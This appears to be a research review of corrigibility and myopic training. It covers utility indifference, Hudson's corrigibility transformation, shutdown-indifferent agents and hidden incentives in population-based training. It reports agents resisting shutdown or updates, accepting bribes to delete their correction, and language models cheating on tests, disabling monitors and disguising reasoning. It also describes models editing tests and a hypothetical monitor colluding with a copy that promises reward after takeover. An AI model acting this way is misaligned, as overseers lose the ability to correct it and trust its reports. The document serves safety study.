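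Armstrong's rule avoids the guesswork because the agent computes the adjustment itself at the moment of the press. In Holtman's simulation, the agent with this correction never lobbied, however much influence Holtman gave it. Without the correction, an agent with enough influence delayed the press for all 25 steps.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends the method to repeated changes. When the reward function changes from p to i, the agent receives that step's ordinary reward plus

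V(p) − V(i),

where V(p) is the total it could expect from then on if p stayed in force for ever, and V(i) is the same for i. Holtman proves that this agent always picks an action that would be best if its current reward function were permanent. In other words, it acts like a TI-ignoring agent. The difference is that a compensated agent can forecast the change accurately, because the payment cancels the effect of the change on its score.

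### What compensation leaves out

Both kinds of agent again gain by blocking the message if a warehouse computer removes the materials for A as soon as the instruction changes. The agent can then expect nothing more from A, so V(p) is 0 and the agent gets no compensation for the lost hours. Holtman also proves that, if the input terminal is suitably isolated from the rest of the world, the agent is indifferent to who controls its later instructions.

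A designer could compensate the agent for the materials too by making it behave as if the message could never come. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this effective disbelief in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. They point out that an agent that disbelieves in an event will bet against it at any odds. Such an agent might sign a contract that saves it one minute if no message comes and ruins its user if one does.

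Soares and colleagues found other gaps, which Carey and Everitt summarise. A compensated agent has no reason to maintain equipment that only matters during a shutdown, to make sure it receives the right instruction, or to avoid building helpers that won't shut down. Holtman adds that it might take its own button apart for spare parts. Carey examined a naive version of the rule, which sets the agent's compensation to the reward it expects once it has reached a state where somebody might press the button. This agent may still gain by avoiding such states.

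Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference can produce an agent that obeys shutdown requests and benefits its user. But their proof assumes that the agent's ordinary work leaves the user informed enough to request shutdown when necessary and leaves the agent able to comply, and indifference to a request guarantees neither.

Holtman argues that the problem with helpers and successors comes partly from a model that places the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. When Holtman's simulation placed the function inside the world, the agent avoided changes that would make its successor choose differently, and so preserved its own correction. But the agent accepted an offer of six extra petrol cars to delete the correction, and then began to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function raised the necessary bribe to about 5,000 cars, but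 also let a blackmailer extract cars by threatening to change the function.

The agent can also fail in a simpler way, without a bribe. Holtman let the agent press or disable the button, and varied how doing so affected output in that step. If output fell by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If output stayed the same, the agent had no preference, and if output rose by 1%, it always either pressed or disabled the button. Compensation makes the agent indifferent to whether its goal changes, so even a tiny side benefit can determine what it does.

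### A refusal that the agent doesn't use

Hudson takes a different approach, the corrigibility transformation, which turns almost any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates. It first lets the agent refuse updates without giving anything up. Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses any update sent during that step and one that accepts it. An agent that can refuse this way has no reason to spend an hour blocking the message.

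The designer then replaces the goal with one that counts only the present step. For action a in state s, the agent's score is

Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × (1 if it accepts, 0 if it refuses).

Q is the total reward the agent would earn under the original goal if it took the action, refused any update and kept pursuing that goal. The bonus δ is a small positive number.

The table shows how an agent on task A scores its options in hour 1, with δ = 0.1. The first column of numbers gives each option's value under the original goal, when the agent can't refuse updates and counts only hours spent on A.

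| Action in hour 1 | Original goal | Transformed goal, refusing | Transformed goal, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on A | 6.5 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Block the message | 9 | 9 | 9.1 |
| Provoke the switch | 2 | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent works and accepts. In hour 3, when the message may arrive, refusing would be worth 8 under the original goal and accepting 4.5. Under the transformed goal, they are worth 8 and 8.1, because that goal credits an action with the future that refusal would have brought, even if the agent accepts.

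A short horizon alone would not achieve this. If the designer rewarded each action immediately with its value under the original goal, the agent would choose from the first column and block the message. The free refusal raises the score for working from 6.5 to 10, so blocking no longer has an advantage.

The agent gets the same 0.1 bonus for choosing to accept updates whether or not one arrives that hour, so provoking one doesn't increase the bonus.

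A TI-ignoring agent would also compute these scores of 10 and 9, but it has to assume something false about its later selves. Hudson's score is based on a real option, refusing the update, which the agent declines. A model can therefore learn the score by refusing updates and recording what happens. The method also works with the warehouse computer, because refusing the update leaves the instruction and the materials as they were. It fails if the user removes the materials in person before sending the message, since refusing the message won't bring them back.

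### What the theorems establish

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if its goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through the designated channel. Hudson proves (Theorem 3.1) that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any "basic" goal, meaning one that places no value on which goal the agent has. This holds because, with a discount factor of 0, the score depends only on what would happen if the agent refused updates, and in that case the goal survives anyway.

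The theorem also shows that the transformation does not reduce performance before the first update request. The new goal makes the same basic actions optimal as the old one, apart from the choice to accept the update. This result requires Condition 1, which is roughly that two agents taking the same action have the same effect on the world, even if their goals differ. The condition fails if people can read an agent's goal and respond to it. Hudson expects such failures to favour the transformed agent, because people should be more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct.

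"No cost" here means that the transformed agent performs no worse than an agent that refuses every update. Like a TI-ignoring agent, it would spend five hours building the machine for task A, even though the user may well switch tasks before the machine is finished. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard, but that standard also assumes that no update changes the goal.

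People may also want to stop an action halfway through. Hudson calls a goal interruptible if it is corrigible and the chance of such an interruption never changes which actions are best. Suppose an hour's work in an open workshop yields 1, but one time in five a supervisor stops the agent halfway. An hour's work behind a locked door yields 0.95, and nobody can stop it. A myopic agent rewarded for what it actually produces averages 0.9 in the workshop, so it locks the door even though it counts only the present hour.

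Theorem 3.5 generalises this case by showing that every interruptible goal must be myopic and must score an action without regard to its actual results. The theorem assumes that for every action, the agent has another that is more likely to bring an update but otherwise has nearly the same effects (Condition 2). If the score depended on actual results, the agent could gain by choosing between such actions according to their risk of interruption. The transformed goal avoids this because it scores the workshop at 1, its yield if there is no interruption.

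Hudson calls such goals "non-consequentialist", which is slightly misleading because the score still includes a forecast of consequences. The score resembles approval in MONA, except that the forecast comes from the AI system instead of an overseer. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Hudson proves that this removes any incentive to tamper with the goal or the forecast, since a change made by the action would come too late to affect the score.

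### Shutdown tiles, fruit and a monitor

Hudson first tested the method in a gridworld with two tiles on the way to the target, each of which triggers a shutdown 90% of the time. One tile represents the designated channel and the other an unauthorised shutdown, and each has its own button that disables it. The agent should disable the unauthorised tile, leave the designated one working and accept a shutdown from it. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. When both tiles were active at the start, the agents behaved as follows.

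| Training | Accepted the designated shutdown | Refused it | Disabled that channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The tile triggers a shutdown only 90% of the time, so 89% is about as high as possible. When both tiles were inactive, the transformed agent always reached the target. Agents that could not refuse did worst, because most of them disabled the channel instead, and fewer than half reached the target.

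In the second gridworld, an agent earns reward for picking fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes the agent pick only ripe fruit. Standard agents almost always refused the update. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit, and also picked fewer ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted the update in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on how much fruit there was. Giving agents a large reward for accepting worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where it was scarce. The reward also led agents to ignore ripe fruit beside them and look for supervised fruit that would get them updated, which is a mild form of provoking an instruction.

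For language models, Hudson put the transformed goal into the prompt. Three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, each received 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution can pass. In the prompt, Hudson told them to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. In one version, the goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and the model could switch off the monitor by writing a settings file. In the transformed version, the model was to think and write as if it would switch off the monitor, but leave it on.

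| Averages over three models | Can't disable the monitor | Can disable it | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The monitor caught nearly all the cheating in every version. The transformed models cheated as often as before, but they no longer interfered with the mechanism that could stop them. The transformation can therefore make an agent correctable without improving its goal, so it is useful only if somebody is watching the agent and can fix the goal.

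This is weak evidence about how the method would work in practice. The transformed prompt included an explicit instruction not to disable the monitor, so the fall from 73.4% to 1.0% may mostly show that the models follow instructions. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting, because the prompt still suggested that disguise could help. When Kimi-K2.5 had no way to disable the monitor, it tried to disguise its reasoning in 42% of cases, much as gridworld agents that couldn't refuse went for the button. Under the transformed goal, this fell to 0.2%. But only the other versions of the prompt included an instruction not to get caught, which may explain part of the difference. Hudson expects training to instil the goal more robustly than a prompt, but hasn't yet tested this on language models.

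### Where the transformation could fail

Free refusal removes the agent's reason to give up reward to block an update, but it doesn't discourage blocking when the agent loses nothing by it. Hudson acknowledges this and recommends building the update channel so that the agent always loses at least a little reward by disrupting it. That may be hard to guarantee. If switching off the message receiver saves power worth 0.01, the transformed agent values working with the receiver off at 10.11 and working with it on at 10.1. It therefore switches the receiver off, even though it would have accepted any message that arrived. The bonus doesn't help because the agent collects it either way.

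Hudson also warns that an agent may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect, and may do serious damage before anybody sends an update. As a partial remedy, Hudson suggests combining the transformation with methods that reward cautious actions.

Outside a toy world, nobody can calculate Q exactly, so the score also depends on how well a second part of the same neural network, called a critic, learns to predict it. The critic needs examples of what happens when the agent refuses updates, but training teaches the agent to accept them. If refusals become too rare, the critic's estimates may drift towards what happens after acceptance. In the ten-hour job, the score for working would then fall from 10 towards 6.5, and once it dropped below 9, the agent would block the message.

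Hudson suggests making "accept" take effect only some of the time during training, so that the critic still gets examples of refused updates. The critic can also learn from every step in which no update arrives, because accepting and refusing then lead to the same results. A critic trained for accuracy might have an incentive to steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict, and Hudson proposes to remove this incentive by making two critics compete. These ideas seem sensible, but they require letting the agent refuse corrections during at least part of its training. A designer might reasonably hesitate to allow that for a very capable system outside a simulation.

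To cover helpers, Hudson extends the transformation so that the agent can also refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, and adds a penalty for creating agents that don't accept updates. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests that, for now, designers could approximate the list by including any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. An agent can then gain by finding a method that the list leaves out, a problem that the transformation otherwise avoids.

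### Comparing only histories of equal length

Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons, which Thorstad restates, concerns agents that prefer what they expect if the button is pressed to what they expect if it isn't, or the reverse. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes agents without such a preference. As Hudson describes the idea, the agent compares only histories of the same length, so it won't give anything up to make its own history longer.

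Suppose the message in the ten-hour job shuts the agent down after hour 3 instead of switching its task. If the agent works, the result is either a three-hour history worth 3 or a ten-hour history worth 10. If it blocks the message, the result is a ten-hour history worth 9. The agent compares the 9 with the 10 and works. It never compares either with the 3, so the risk of a short history gives it no reason to block.

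Hudson objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. It might spend its first three hours preparing for seven more that it will almost certainly not get, which could reduce its performance and leave it less than fully corrigible. The rule also doesn't seem to stop the agent from resisting a change of task. A history that switches to task B after hour 3 still lasts ten hours, so an agent that cares only about task A can compare it with other ten-hour histories and would block the switch.

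### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate scores instead of trying to make an ordinary goal harmless. The scores are for deferring to its overseer, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ decreasing in that order. The gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation.

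For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has as little impact as possible. It pursues the task only within these limits. The result holds even if the overseer is irrational or poorly informed. The agent's deference is not very surprising, because the deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down, and a large enough reward for waiting will make an agent wait. Designers still have to define truth and impact well enough to score them, and someone must approve every action. Nayebi also proves that obedience doesn't ensure a good outcome, since an overseer who always says yes may approve something harmful.

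Extending the proof to many steps is harder, because one unapproved action might raise the agent's reward at every later step. Nayebi deals with this by requiring the safety margin for each rule, meaning the least that a violation costs the agent in the current step, to exceed

2M × γ/(1 − γ),

where M is an upper limit on the size of the reward in one step. This expression limits how much a violation could gain the agent later, and it grows quickly with γ. At γ = 0.9 it is 18 times M.

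According to Nayebi, even the best weights can meet the requirement only if γ is below 1/3. The ranking of the weights makes the limit stricter. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't be larger than α₄, and M is more than four times α₄ because it includes α₄ and three larger weights. The requirement therefore implies that γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the size of the rewards (clipping), but doesn't work out how this would affect the margins, which come from the same rewards.

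The theorem also allows for errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning, but its guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of steps grows. With γ near 1/9 and ten steps, the bound on the probability of a violation includes a factor of more than 400 million, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny. The real probability may be far lower than the bound, but Nayebi reports no experiments that test this. At γ = 1/9, a reward two steps ahead counts for only about 1% of its value, so without clipping, the proof covers only agents that are close to myopic.

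## Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted system?

MONA's theorem and Nayebi's proof describe agents that give little or no weight to later steps. Developers can't write that property directly into a large neural network. They choose what to reward, and training produces some system that scores well. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on designing short-sighted agents, therefore separates myopic training from myopic cognition, which the training may produce but doesn't guarantee.

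"Myopia" can refer to three things. A training signal is myopic if only the current step's reward reinforces an action. A system's behaviour is myopic if it acts as though only the current step mattered. Its aims are myopic if it has no preferences about what happens after the current step.

A system can behave short-sightedly and still have long-term aims. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It has a reason to do well in training, because it can then influence what happens after deployment. Training therefore favours it. This would probably hold even if each reward covered only one step, since the AI could take the best-scoring action every time.

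Short-sighted aims can also produce behaviour that looks far-sighted. In an example from the essay on myopia, an agent that presses a button gains 1 now and loses 10 in the next episode (one complete attempt at a training task). An agent that cares only about its present reward presses the button, but an agent whose only aim at every moment is not to press buttons leaves it alone, as a patient agent would. Any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted aim, so knowing that a system is short-sighted is never enough to show that it is safe.

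### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a myopic training signal reliably produces myopic behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive, as when a recommender makes its users more predictable. Such changes aren't always bad, since a system that warns drivers of collisions ought to make collisions rarer. An incentive to cause them is "hidden" if the system would not learn to act on it, however long it trained. With a myopic learner, the incentive should stay hidden, because changing the data can improve only later performance.

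In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't observe. Its rewards are as follows.

| Previous action | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 a step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Here the researchers want the agent to defect, because that would show that it considers only the current step's reward. They trained it with the policy-gradient method REINFORCE and set the discount factor to 0.

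Agents trained only this way almost never failed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still trained with a discount factor of 0, and the rewards didn't change. But when the population was large and the intervals were short, agents often failed the test by learning to cooperate.

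A second test gave the same result for prediction. The learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is 0 for both. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step, but that guess adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error now. Ordinary learners didn't accept this extra error to make the next step easier, but learners under population-based training did.

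The ten-hour job shows how the two levels of training can favour opposite behaviours. Suppose a developer trains a hundred myopic agents with task B at 2 an hour. Step-by-step training favours working in hour 1. But over many jobs, an agent that happens to provoke the switch averages 16, while one that waits averages 13.5. If the developer regularly replaces the lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones, based on these averages, provoking the switch spreads through the population.

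Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, so the loop's longer time horizon isn't the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the benefit. An agent that switches to defection gets 1/2 once and −1/2 after that, while the cooperators get 0, so it becomes a candidate for overwriting.

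Two more experiments separated these explanations. When the researchers used REINFORCE as the outer loop, to maximise the total reward over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. They also ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, and it failed in 10 of 30 runs. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. In the failed runs, its value estimates for the two actions stayed close, at about −0.07, and it kept cooperating most of the time.

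The Q-learning failures occurred only when the researchers gave the agent one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour when the agent can't observe everything that affects its reward, but it gives little evidence of how often this would matter.

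### Recommenders that change their audience

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in whatever topic the system puts at the top, and the more that article interests them, the more often they visit. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the next click. The researchers compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 trained using population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times.

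Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Better predictions may explain some of this, so the researchers also compared systems at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the incentive.

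The researchers built these effects into the simulation, which they call an extremely crude picture of reality. The results also depended on the audience starting out evenly mixed and on visiting habits changing faster than interests. They are evidence that the choice of training method can increase a system's influence on people, but they don't measure how much influence real recommenders have.

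The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up reward now, the benefit goes to whichever rival arrives next, so the outer loop no longer favours the sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping cut cooperation nearly to the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and comparisons at every step. Context swapping also prevented every Q-learning failure.

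Context swapping didn't work for the recommenders. It barely affected how much the audience changed under population-based training, and it slowed learning when that training wasn't used. The copies of the audience had become different from one another, so a recommender that suited one no longer suited the next. The same problem would probably arise with real users, who also differ from one another.

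A company can create an outer loop without population-based training if it trains several assistants and keeps the one whose users renew their subscriptions. This also selects for later results. The selection is much weaker because it chooses among a few systems rather than thousands, but it can favour slow influence that no single training reward encouraged.

### Could a system acquire long-term aims by itself?

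Krueger and colleagues isolated the effect of an outer loop in experiments. The evidence for other arguments about how long-term aims could arise is much weaker.

Language models first learn to predict text by people, who plan ahead. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think that a model learning to imitate people plausibly also learns to imitate their drives, such as self-preservation. Text about AI also tends to treat all copies of a model as one individual, which could lead a model to care about rewards that go to other copies. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026) cites a suggestive case in which researchers asked a model to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier, even though nobody would apply it to that episode.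 The post treats this as weak evidence because the researchers had built the model to exhibit reward hacking.

Another argument concerns inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions before others that fit equally well. "Get as much reward as possible" is a simpler goal than the same goal with an end date, so training might find the unlimited version first. But simplicity can also favour short-sighted aims. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a system with a hidden long-term goal must also work out whether high reward still serves that goal. In training it always does, so this extra reasoning has no effect and might disappear. Neither argument is backed by measurements, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

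Copies of a short-sighted agent might also cooperate across time. If every agent presses the button, each gains 1 from pressing and loses 10 because its predecessor pressed, for a total of −9. If none presses it, each gets 0. An agent that expects its predecessors to reason as it does may conclude that if it refrains, they probably refrained too. It would then leave the button alone for the sake of its own present reward. However, its predecessor has already acted, and pressing earns 1 more whatever the predecessor did. One commenter on the essay about myopia therefore expects ordinary policy-gradient training to teach agents not to cooperate in this way, if the training includes similar situations. The ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma fit this prediction. The learners under population-based training did cooperate, but they were far too simple to reason about their copies.

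The essay suggests giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which they always defect against copies of themselves and never make bargains across time. A capable agent might gain by rewriting itself to accept such bargains, so it would also need a rule against that. Another commenter expects this to be about as hard as aligning the agent.

Finally, an agent might not know which step it is in. Suppose pressing the button earns 1 now but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns more than a 10% chance to being past that step expects to lose by pressing, even though it counts only its own present reward. Similarly, a model that can't tell training from real use might consider, in each setting, what its action would lead to in the other. The arithmetic is sound, but the essay gives no evidence that a trained system has behaved this way for this reason.

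### One action, one episode or longer

Developers normally give a language model a single reward at the end of a task, and this reward reinforces every action along the way. *Fitness-Seekers* considers what goals a model might develop if it learned to pursue reward for its own sake. Its goal might be a high reward for the whole episode, the highest possible discounted return on its current action, or deployment, even if this requires giving up reward.

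If an episode has one undiscounted reward at the end, every action in it has the same return, so training doesn't favour a model that cares about the whole episode over one that cares only about the present action, or the reverse. The difference matters when each action receives its own reward, as in MONA. Redwood Research expects MONA to favour models that care only about the return on the present action, though it may also produce a model that has a set of habits and no such aim.

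Redwood Research suggests that developers could train a model this way and then set the approval to zero when they use it. Every action would again earn the final reward, so the model would work towards it as capably as an ordinary one. This might be safer, because a model can hardly seize power in a single action and its separate actions would have to cooperate. But it would also restore the incentives that MONA removed, such as the incentive to provoke a switch to a high-reward task B. Redwood Research is not much reassured by the need for cooperation, because an action that gained control of the rewards could reward the earlier ones for their help while giving up almost nothing.

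The risk from a model that cares about the whole episode depends on how long it believes the episode is. If its reward covers only one short programming task, it has little time to do serious harm, but if it regards months of use as one episode, it could gain from much slower plans.

Short-sighted training might also produce a system that cares about later episodes. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* gives a 55% chance that reward-seeking models in the near future will care only about the current episode. It gives 25% to models that care about later episodes and hide this during training, and 20% to models that care about them without hiding it. These percentages are one judgement about a question that experiments haven't settled. Training can penalise concern for later episodes when episodes interact. For example, if developers reward a model for confessing what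 it did in an earlier episode, a model that covers up to protect future rewards loses reward now. If episodes never interact, training may do nothing to remove the concern.

A horizon measured in steps doesn't limit how far ahead in calendar time a system might look, because the reward for its present action could arrive years later. Redwood Research describes a model that monitors another copy of itself. The copy could argue that, once it has taken over, it will reward the monitor for staying silent. To keep this promise, the copy would only need to find the record of that episode and train on it with a high reward.

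Redwood Research considers it unclear how much to worry about this. A short-sighted monitor may not care about distant rewards, or may not believe the promise. Deleting the monitor's records could serve as a precaution, since nobody could then reward that episode later. These arguments concern what a model might do and don't rest on observations of models accepting such offers.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

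A model that wants high reward behaves like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader (the process that scores the model's work) rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what the model believes the grader rewards.

In one experiment, two copies of a model are each trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy used the first style 90% of the time and the second copy used it 10% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 80 percentage points. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, so the copies have no examples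 of AI behaviour to imitate.

The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others wanted the same. Stating the preference in the prompt was also unreliable, because capable models sometimes recognised it as a test.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was mostly right, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

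They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from reinforcement learning without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises.

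To test honesty, another experiment required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time if it believed the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did.

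Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks, where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. For one of the style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

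This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader than to the people the grader is supposed to represent. But it comes from one full training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The results also don't show how far ahead these models look. A model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks reward to protect a long-term goal would both respond to the grader in this test. A similar experiment could measure how far ahead a model looks more directly by giving two copies of it opposite beliefs about whether a later reward will arrive.

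### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues propose "consequence-invariant" training for a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not reward it, adjust it or choose between versions of it based on what its predictions cause after release. It can still forecast the effects of an action, including the release of its own forecast, but its training does not reward it when one effect occurs rather than another.

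Their formal definition uses rearrangements of possible futures, written σ, that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails on a future coin toss is a simple example. A predictor Q has the required symmetry if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such rearrangement, where x is the given information and y the statement in question. If Q gives heads a probability of 50%, it must give tails 50% too. A predictor that shaded its forecast to 60% because it favoured a world with heads would break the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian answer has this property. They don't offer it as a practical test, because finding a violation would require knowing which rearrangement to try.

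They then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Before training begins, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply it. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of danger, and that C is small because training gives no signal that favours such coordination.

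The result depends mostly on those two arguments, since the bound follows easily once C and R are small. An outer loop is one way C could become large. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid developers to choose between versions based on the errors those versions make after release, which would rule out population-based training on live users. But what happens after release may enter a later predictor's data as ordinary evidence, and their guarantee covers only a single predictor. A company that abandoned whole designs because of their commercial results would reintroduce some selection for consequences, which would be hard to prevent.

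The restriction matters when the system forecasts instructions. Suppose a user tends to follow the system's prediction about whether they will switch to task B. If developers selected predictors for accuracy after release, forecasts near 0% or 100% would do best, because they would make the user's choice easy to predict. In the proposed design, the surrounding software must use explicit rules that people can inspect to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts.

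One essential part of the design, which separates facts from mere claims in the training data, still exists only as a list of requirements. The predictor also isn't an agent, and its guarantee doesn't cover agents that people build with it. A developer who wanted such a system to do the ten-hour job would have to write an objective into the surrounding software that specifies how many hours to count and which instruction to score them by.
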